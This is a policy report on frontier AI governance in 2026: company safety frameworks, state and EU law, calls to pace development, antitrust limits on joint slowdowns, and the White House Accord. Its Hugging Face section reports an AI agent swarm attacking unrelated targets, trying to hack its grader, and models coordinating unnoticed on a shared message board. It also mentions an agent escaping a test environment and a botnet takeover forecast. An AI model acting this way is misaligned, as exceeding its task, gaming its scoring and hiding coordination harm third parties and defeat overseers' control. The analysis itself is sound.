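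The closest thing to a test came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. ControlPlane Labs accused the company of leaving out safeguards that its own framework required against misaligned behaviour, and reported that OpenAI had called the wording "ambiguous". The relevant passage of the *Preparedness Framework* requires a report on such safeguards if a model has high capability in any tracked area, such as cybersecurity. However, the passage appears in a table of "potential" responses, beside the entry for models that can work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI could therefore argue that the requirement applied only to models that also had that ability. The unclear wording benefits OpenAI, because a regulator would have to settle what it meant before proving a breach.

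### Voluntary federal review

The federal government took a lighter approach than California. A 2026 executive order invited certain frontier developers to give the government limited access to new models for a short period before release, so that it could check them for national security and cybersecurity risks. According to BBB National Programs, the order gave participating companies no legal protection in return. The order also created a clearinghouse for information on AI-related cyber threats. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models, has separate agreements with several developers, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

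Through review, the government can learn of a danger before the public faces it, an advantage over laws that act only after a breach. But evaluators who learn what a model can do gain no power over what the company does next. The derivatives dealers' voluntary reports in 1995 had the same limit. BBB National Programs, which has an interest in the question because it runs self-regulation schemes, argues that accountability also needs standards, independent evaluation and a way to check a company's conduct against its promises.

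A compulsory review would not be enough either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The evaluation would therefore restrain companies only as far as CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

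The government has stronger powers outside the review. On 12 June 2026, soon after the order, it took export-control action over cybersecurity concerns about Anthropic's latest models. Three days later, Politico reported that the government might soften the measure. Such powers can make a company take officials' concerns seriously, but Anthropic had not broken a published standard that other developers could follow.

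### The five tests

| Test | Revised company frameworks | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code | Federal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Each company binds only itself | Five to eight large developers | Developers that offer powerful models in the EU, including those that refused the Code | Developers that choose to take part |
| Precision | Companies' own thresholds, some tied to competitors | A clear duty to publish, with most content left to the company | General duties, with more detail in the Code | No standard that a model must pass |
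| Verification | Mostly internal, with some outside review at Anthropic | Incident reports and whistleblowers, but no routine inspection | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | Government tests before release |
| Penalty | Bad publicity | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None for declining |
| Cost of leaving | Bad publicity | No way to resign, but a company can rewrite its framework | Loss of the European market | None |

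The European rules come closest to a binding commitment because a company that refuses the Code is still bound by the act, though the penalties are still untested. SB 53 is just as hard to opt out of, but a company can partly avoid its obligations by promising less.

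## June to September 2026: rival AI leaders say they would slow down together

The laws in California, New York and the European Union make companies publish or follow safety policies but do not limit how fast a company may improve its models. In the summer of 2026, leaders of several AI companies began saying they would welcome a slower pace if their rivals slowed too.

Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow or pause its work if others at the frontier verifiably did so. An essay from the Anthropic Institute that month discussed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not think AI had reached that point but was alarmed by how fast AI was speeding up its own development. Anthropic saw little use in stopping alone, arguing that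 a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it thought was missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

OpenAI thought governments should decide. Companies might meet Anthropic's condition among themselves, but no company controls whether a government acts. Amodei also wanted a stronger government role. On 10 June he argued that the government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous AI deployments, which went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

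### The Hugging Face incident

In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents, or AI models acting by themselves, that attacked targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its performance. OpenAI then discovered that models in training had been able to use what amounted to a shared message board for months, according to Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

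Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is one person's forecast, but the incident showed how hard it would be to verify a safety promise. OpenAI had full access to its own systems and still took months to notice what its models could do, so even an honest assurance from the company could have been wrong. A competitor would have had much less chance of noticing.

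After the Bhopal disaster, the chairman of the company responsible called the accident an industry issue. This time the argument came from Amodei, the head of a competitor. He wrote that every frontier company should act "as if OAI-HF [the Hugging Face break-in] had happened to them", and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. He had no blame for the break-in to share with others, though the alarm did support policies he already favoured.

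### The July letter

On 28 July, staff at competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list that the user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day shows 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. The total later reached 1,324, according to the AI blogger Willison.

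The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI and Anthropic also posted messages of support from their official accounts, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self improvement*. The next day Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, Axios reported.

The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools for a joint slowdown, which they said did not exist. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, but wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing alone. Their request was more specific than the 2023 statement on extinction, which had named no one who should act. But most of the signatories were employees, who could not commit their companies to anything.

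Two of them left comments suggesting different next steps. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and called for coordination. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, thought the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, and wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

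### Amodei's three steps

In the week before 12 September, OpenAI postponed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned that week and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on his own website. He argued for a slower pace because of the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he thought had sped up progress drastically since about the start of summer.

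He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

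Anthropic committed only to the first step, letting inspectors in whatever its rivals did. It did not promise to slow down alone. Under the pacing Amodei described, companies could keep training models but would take "adequate time" to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

The evaluators would check whether a company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during training. This could greatly shorten the delay before anyone notices a breach. METR had investigated the Hugging Face incident only after it happened.

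Amodei wanted governments to act at each step, by requiring the other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment, supporting forms of coordination that were "legally challenging" for competitors, and negotiating abroad.

He had thought a pause made little sense when a prominent open letter called for one in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He called current models a "gold mine of insight" and believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the related argument that safety research needs time at each stage of development, even if AI systems do most of it.

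### What the other leaders endorsed

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records that the heads of three rival developers responded within nine hours. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's post more fully.

| Leader | Time on 12 September (US Eastern) | What he said about pace | What he promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI | About 11 a.m. | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
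| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 12.30 p.m. | "we need to pace the frontier" | Independent evaluators with employee-like access |
| Demis Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind | 7 p.m. | The direction was correct, but "the details need working through" | Nothing specific |

Only Altman made a promise that an outsider could later check, and it was about inspection. None of the three accepted a specific limit on development, but chatbot subscribers still filed an antitrust suit over their posts six days later. Berkowitz doubted whether the companies agreed on what oversight or "slow" meant.

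Vague terms made agreement easier, because a leading company can support a slowdown expecting to stay ahead while a trailing company supports it expecting to catch up. They cannot both be right, and a precise limit would force at least one of them to reconsider.

The safety-standards body that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were reportedly planning was narrower than Amodei's plan. It could provide the common standards in his second step, but standards alone do not limit the pace of development, and SpaceXAI and Meta were not part of the group.

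### When a conditional promise works

A conditional commitment suits the assurance problem. Suppose the two firms in the earlier example can sign a pact that binds them only if both sign. If one firm signs and its rival refuses, the firm is still free to race and earn 1, instead of the 0 it would get by holding back alone. If both sign, each earns 3. Signing therefore leaves neither firm worse off and removes the risk of stopping alone.

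A looser promise may achieve nothing, because if each company says it will slow down once the other has, both can keep racing without breaking their word. They need a signal to start slowing down at the same time. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from before the 2026 debate, uses a failed safety test as the signal. In one of its four versions, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails. The other versions range from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to test and pause.

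The companies also need to believe the inspectors. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is secretly racing, and would be ruined if it slowed down alone. With the earlier payoffs, it must be at least 83 per cent sure that its rival isn't racing before it slows down. If evaluators clear every honest company but catch half of the secret racers, clearing the rival would raise the firm's confidence from 50 to 67 per cent. They would have to catch 80 per cent of the secret racers to raise it to 83 per cent.

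A conditional promise to slow down costs a company nothing if the condition can never be met, and little if it is unlikely to be. For example, a company might privately want to race, stand to lose $10 billion by slowing down, and be unable to escape its promise once the condition is met. If the condition has an even chance of being met, the promise has an expected cost of $5 billion, and the company probably won't make it. If the chance is 1 per cent, the expected cost is $100 million, which good publicity might easily repay, so the promise is poor evidence that the company is sincere.

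*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an older example from OpenAI's Charter, in which OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. But if OpenAI judges which projects are value-aligned and how close they are, it can keep competing without clearly breaking this commitment.

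Anthropic's June statement had a similar weakness. It described what the company expected to do without promising it, and the tools to verify a joint slowdown did not yet exist. "Others at the frontier" could also include a Chinese developer that would never agree. The September commitment to evaluators is better evidence of sincerity, because inspection would make the condition easier to meet, and a company that wanted the condition to remain unmet would have little reason to support inspection.

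### Fear and self-interest

Some people inside the companies were clearly afraid. Coxon said that those building the systems believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 per cent. The 267 people who signed the July letter anonymously gained no personal publicity from it.

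OpenAI also accepted some cost. As well as postponing Astra, it announced on 12 September that it would not sell shares to the public that year. Altman told Fortune that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Companies delay share offerings for many reasons, so his explanation is not conclusive, but the decision makes it less likely that OpenAI was seeking publicity for an imminent offering.

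That theory fits Anthropic better. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race when its chief executive called for slowing it. Anthropic was also preparing its own share offering, had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the offering. Trent thinks that Anthropic has long used existential risk as marketing, and that the word "frontier" in Amodei's proposal "functions like a moat", a barrier that protects the leaders from new competitors.

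Berkowitz suggests that all four companies had a defensive motive. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced systems illegal. By publicly putting safety first, the companies might avoid a crackdown whose terms others would set. The chemical makers and derivatives dealers had hoped to head off legislation the same way.

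David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour. A refusal would not prove this, because a company that sincerely fears the danger may still refuse to slow down while Google and SpaceXAI continue. Slowing down before its rivals would be stronger evidence of a company's sincerity, because it carries a competitive disadvantage that talk does not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published that November, Amodei described voluntary actions that Anthropic had taken towards the principles he proposed for AI legislation.

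Amodei could both believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and expect Anthropic to profit from the rules he proposes. The design of those rules therefore matters more than his motives, particularly who chooses the evaluators and whether a limit on pace would restrict the leading company as much as its rivals.

### China, the president and investors

Amodei accepted that China limited what his second step could achieve. He wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. Yet he also wanted an extra year or two for safety research. With a six-month lead, companies in democratic countries could gain at most six months of that time by themselves. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that slowed Chinese developers.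 Berkowitz saw no sign of similar second thoughts in China.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal. If that failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

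In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) writes that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and thinks this matters more than being a few months ahead in research, which is how critics measure the lead. As AI improves, computing power increasingly substitutes for researchers, so the country with more of it can run more experiments at once.

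Parrack also considers that this advantage might fail if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not, or if the export controls restricting China's supply of chips stopped working. Without pooling, five American companies that split nine units of computing power equally would have 1.8 each, compared with one unit for a single Chinese project. Parrack's argument therefore supports a slowdown more strongly if the American companies can work together.

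President Trump opposed a slowdown. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, welcomed "a storm of Truth Social posts" in which Trump presented AI as a contest to win. Trump's opposition was a serious obstacle because every step of Amodei's plan depended partly on the government. Companies could admit evaluators without his help, but they could not make their rivals do so or negotiate with China on behalf of the United States.

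Investors were another obstacle. OpenAI's decision disappointed people who had hoped for a very large share offering, and Anthropic was about to raise money from the public on the strength of its growth. Berkowitz thought the choice might be between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches". That may be true for the industry as a whole, but a company overtaken by a faster rival could lose far more.

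### No agreed measure of pace

The leaders who wanted to slow down had not agreed on what to measure. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when companies in a given jurisdiction develop AI above a specified level of capability. OpenAI's delay to Astra's launch does not count under that definition, because the company had already built the model.

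Regulators could instead limit the computing power used for training, the use of AI to do AI research, or how often companies release models. A company could comply with one of these limits while still doing what another would restrict. If the rule covered only public releases, for example, a company could keep improving its models in secret and use them to build their successors, which worried the signatories in July.

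A percentage limit also needs a starting point. If a company is improving its models three times as fast as a year ago and cuts that rate by a third, it is still improving them twice as fast as it was a year ago. It can truthfully claim to have slowed down, but a rival that never sped up would be more likely to object than to slow down too. Amodei expected that under his plan "progress will still seem fast".

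### The five tests

The table separates the two parts of Amodei's plan that companies could begin among themselves, as they stood in mid-September 2026.

| Test | Embedded evaluators | Joint limits on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Anthropic and OpenAI | Companies in democratic countries, if they agree |
| Precision | Access like an employee's | No agreed measure |
| Verification | The evaluators themselves | Would rely on the evaluators |
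| Penalty | Bad publicity | None, because no agreement existed |
| Cost of leaving | Bad publicity | None yet |

Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The history of Bear Stearns supports part of this objection, since SEC staff noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but did not make it fix them.

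The lack of a penalty matters less if the companies face an assurance problem, in which each would slow down if it knew the others would too. If one company would rather race while the others hold back, evaluators can only report what it is doing, and if it admitted them voluntarily, it can ask them to leave.

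## Whether competitors may lawfully bind each other: the antitrust dispute of 2026

AI companies that don't want to rely on promises alone could agree on penalties for a breach. But such an agreement would resemble a cartel, in which competitors agree to sell less or charge more, because both need similar remedies against members who cheat. The Nasdaq dealers, for example, kept their spreads wide because they could all see a breach and some were ready to punish it.

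Felstead points out that commitments, verification and consequences for cheating make a pause effective, but they also help a plaintiff prove that competitors made an unlawful agreement. This conflict arises under each of the five tests.

| Test | What would make a pledge more binding | How a plaintiff might describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All the main rivals join | Customers have nowhere else to go |
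| Precision | A clear limit on training or releases | The terms of a restriction on output |
| Verification | Inspectors report to every member | A way for competitors to monitor each other |
| Penalty | Members jointly punish a breach | A boycott |
| Cost of leaving | A company that resigns loses something it needs | The exclusion of a competitor |

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that decides on its own to slow down does not violate it, even if the company hopes its rivals will follow.

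Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, which means they do not consider the companies' reasons. Under the per se rule, companies could lose even if they proved that their joint pause had prevented a disaster.

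Violating antitrust law can be a crime, with up to ten years in prison for an individual, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose 50 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a court finds that a joint slowdown made a year's service worth 5 per cent less. Each subscriber has lost $12, which comes to $600 million in total, and the companies owe three times that, or $1.8 billion. The plaintiffs can collect the whole sum from any one company.

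Antitrust law protects competitors who jointly petition the government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railroads could campaign together for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The same protection should cover AI companies that jointly ask for a legal limit on development, but not a private agreement to observe that limit before the government acts. A judge may admit a lawful petition as evidence of the companies' intent.

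### Three decisions on industry rules

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned Harold Silver, a Texas securities dealer who did not belong to the exchange. The exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to Silver's firms and refused to explain why. The Supreme Court held that this would normally be an illegal boycott. Federal securities law required the exchange to regulate its members, but that law displaced antitrust law only as far as self-regulation required. The exchange lost because self-regulation did not require it to punish anyone without notice, reasons or a chance to reply.

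No statute gives AI companies duties like the exchange's or protects them as the Maloney Act protected NASD. If they jointly persuaded cloud providers to cut off a developer that broke a pledge, giving the developer a fair hearing would help their case but would not give them legal authority. The Court later held in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) that expelling a member without a hearing is not automatically illegal. The legal risk is greatest when the group controls something a competitor needs, which is also when expulsion is most effective as a penalty.

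*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a more serious obstacle to a slowdown. The society's ethics code forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to inferior and dangerous work. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Even under the rule of reason, competitors cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unsafe.

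That is close to the main argument for pacing AI, which is that competition makes companies move too fast. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had done no business with the companies. However, a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had accepted that argument, and might expect years of litigation. A shared safety test can still help a company's case under the rule of reason if it gives customers reliable information about which models are safe, because that improves competition.

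*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how companies can misuse a safety standard. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. One of its expert panels had approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, sued, and a jury found that it had lost $3.8 million, which was tripled under antitrust law.

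Allied Tube argued that it was only trying to influence legislation. The Court rejected this argument because a private association is not a legislature, even if governments usually adopt its code. The Court accepted that private standards can benefit competition when they rest on expert judgement and the procedure keeps self-interested members from controlling the result. A standards body run by the leading AI companies would therefore face less legal risk if outsiders had real power in it.

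### Four possible agreements between AI companies

How would these rules apply to an agreement between companies that sell most of the world's advanced models, if Congress passed no new law?

Sharing incident reports is very likely lawful. If Anthropic tells Google how one of its agents escaped from a test environment, Google can protect its own systems, and neither company sells less. Courts generally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A report that also revealed prices, launch dates or training plans would be riskier, because it could help the companies coordinate. An independent body could remove such details before passing the report on.

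Common tests are probably lawful too, provided that each company decides for itself what to do about a bad result. They would make it easier for customers to compare models. The main danger, as in *Allied Tube*, is that companies use a shared standard to keep competitors out. If the largest developers chose a test that cost $20 million to run, a small rival could argue that they had done so for that purpose. The legal risk also rises if the companies agree not to release any model that fails, because they would be deciding together what customers can buy.

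An agreement to wait a fixed time before release is legally doubtful because it controls when products reach the market. The companies would have a better defence if the wait were short and served a useful joint project. For example, they might pay for a shared team of evaluators and agree to wait 30 days while the team finished its work. They would then argue that the wait made the testing possible, and a court might apply the rule of reason. A six-month wait that applied even after a model had passed every test would be much harder to defend. A plaintiff could also point to a less restrictive alternative, in which each company submits its models for testing and chooses its own release date.

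A joint cap on training would probably be illegal. It limits how good the companies' products can become, and a court could easily treat it as a limit on output. The loss to customers also grows over time. If capability, on some measure, would double every eight months under competition and a cap stretched this to twelve, then after two years customers would have models four times as capable as at the start instead of eight times. A 30-day wait, by contrast, makes every model 30 days late but need not change the interval between models.

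The companies might cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football games. The Court did so because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules. AI companies would struggle to use this argument, since they already sell their models without such an agreement. The NCAA also lost the case.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes a version in which the companies could try to avoid a direct agreement by each signing a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead considers this more defensible than a formal pact, but notes that one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Courts can find a conspiracy in separate contracts if each company signs knowing that its rivals will do the same. A promise that takes effect only if the others sign would make that knowledge easy to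 prove.

### The subscribers' suit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for the Northern District of California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the suit makes a single claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order to end the alleged agreement.

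The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They do not object if a company slows down by itself or asks the government for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. Under this view, OpenAI could lawfully postpone Astra, as it did shortly before the essay appeared, but could not agree with Google on how long to wait.

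The complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and does not allege that the executives' safety concerns are fake (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). After *Professional Engineers*, the plaintiffs have little need to allege that. The table lists the plaintiffs' main evidence and replies the companies could make.

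| Date | Event | How the plaintiffs use it | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Executives sign a letter that mentions "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" | Each company knew it needed its rivals to slow too | The letter was a petition to the government |
| From July | Company representatives meet regularly in a working group | Private coordination had begun | They may have discussed only tests and standards |
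| 12 September | Amodei publishes the essay and three rival leaders respond | An offer and its acceptance | Nobody named a limit or a date |
| 14 September | Altman says OpenAI need not wait for an exemption, and that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" | OpenAI knew the legal risk and went ahead | A company may hold this view and slow down by itself |
| 15 September | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirms that it has worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks | The agreement was already in operation | Joint safety work need not reduce output |

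The table also shows a gap in the case against SpaceXAI. Lehane named only the other three companies, and the main evidence against SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's post that "Dario is right".

The plaintiffs have to show that the companies agreed to do something, not just that their leaders agreed with an essay. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a suit against telephone companies because the plaintiffs had alleged only similar behaviour, which each company might have chosen for its own reasons. The AI plaintiffs have more evidence than that, since the leaders answered each other in public. But Altman's one specific promise was to admit evaluators, which does not by itself reduce what OpenAI sells.

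Acting openly is no defence if companies reached an agreement, and it does not always protect a company that invites a rival to agree, even if the rival never accepts. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, which printed advertising inserts, of using a public call with analysts to invite its only competitor to end a price war, and Valassis settled. Private plaintiffs cannot sue under the law the FTC used, so the subscribers must still prove that the AI companies reached an agreement.

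The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. Their subscriptions cost the same as before, so they claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge": they paid full price for models that improved more slowly than they would have under competition. Levine reports that they concede the effect had not yet appeared in products, because development takes months. To calculate damages, a court would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement, and the companies have not agreed, even among themselves, on how to measure the pace of progress.

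The companies' most natural defence is that their leaders' words bound nobody. If it succeeds, it will support the critics who called those words cheap talk, and it may make executives more careful to keep future promises vague or individual. That would protect the executives in court but make their promises harder for rivals to rely on.

By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had answered the complaint. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October and the others' a day later. The court had not certified a class, and it had scheduled the first case conference for 23 December.

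### Whether the companies need a waiver

Amodei's essay asked the government to mediate talks between companies or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start working to give people confidence in AI's safety.

Both can be right, because they were discussing different activities. A company can admit evaluators and publish their findings without anyone's permission, and it can probably share incident reports too. An agreement among several companies to limit the pace of development, as in the second step of Amodei's plan, would be much riskier. A waiver that covered only conversations might not protect them, since they would need protection for the limit itself as well as the talks.

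Officials and legislators have shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible, because companies might want to coordinate until regulation arrives. But an exemption could reduce the pressure on Congress to regulate, as the derivatives dealers' voluntary reports did in the 1990s.

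Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until the federal government takes the lead.

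Antitrust specialists were also wary of an exemption. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts how the law should treat competitors who agree to slow down for safety, and published their answers anonymously in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The most common view was that Congress should not create an exemption but that guidance from the agencies would help. One expert warned of a "long history" of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought *Professional Engineers* might prevent the agencies from weighing safety against lost competition, and feared that accepting safety as an excuse would invite many other excuses. A third preferred direct regulation, saying the major developers had shown that their incentives did not keep the public safe.

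The agencies could give guidance on a particular plan without new legislation. A company can describe its plan to the Justice Department, which may reply in a business review letter that it does not intend to sue. The FTC can issue a similar advisory opinion. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work under existing law than the dispute over a waiver suggests. The argument is persuasive for tests and incident reports. A letter would offer limited protection for a cap on training, because subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue.

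In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They have since opened a public inquiry on the subject, and Felstead reports that several respondents asked them to protect joint safety work by AI companies.

Informal encouragement from the White House would not give AI companies antitrust immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had set out a procedure for approval and the companies had not followed it.

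The Defense Production Act already provides such a procedure. The president can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies, and those that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The president must first find a possible direct threat to national defence, and the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition could achieve the same purpose. An administration that regards the companies' request as an attempt to protect themselves from competition seems unlikely to make those findings for a slowdown.

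Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified danger thresholds. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would mostly disappear. A law could also bind a company that refused to join, which no waiver can do. Felstead considers a law the least likely option in the near term.

### The position in Europe

An American waiver would not exempt companies that sell in the European Union from EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company that violates it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

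In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. The carmakers had agreed on the size of the tanks for a cleaning fluid, and had assured each other that they would not compete to clean exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. AI companies could reply that they want to slow a dangerous technology, whereas the carmakers held back one that reduced pollution. But the case shows that an agreement can be a cartel even if it concerns engineering rather than prices.

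European law gives the companies a somewhat better defence than *Professional Engineers* does. An agreement is lawful if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Common tests could meet these conditions. To defend a joint cap on training, the companies would have to show that consumers gained more from safer models than they lost from slower progress, and that individual restraint or regulation could not have achieved the same result. They would normally have to judge this themselves before acting, although they can ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new question.

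## September to December 2026: the White House Accord and the pledges that followed

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company signed another joint document, the White House Accord, alongside President Trump. Eleven days earlier, subscribers had sued all four companies over an alleged pact to slow down. The accord sets no limit on the pace of development. The companies promise to supervise their own models, which is legally much safer than a joint slowdown but falls well short of what Amodei had proposed 17 days before the signing.

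Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. The accord's formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the White House calls it an accord on "super intelligence", the term that Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use in place of "artificial intelligence".

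### Four layers of control

The text fits on one page and rests on the idea that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Under the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four things:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
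2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that also assesses whether they work.
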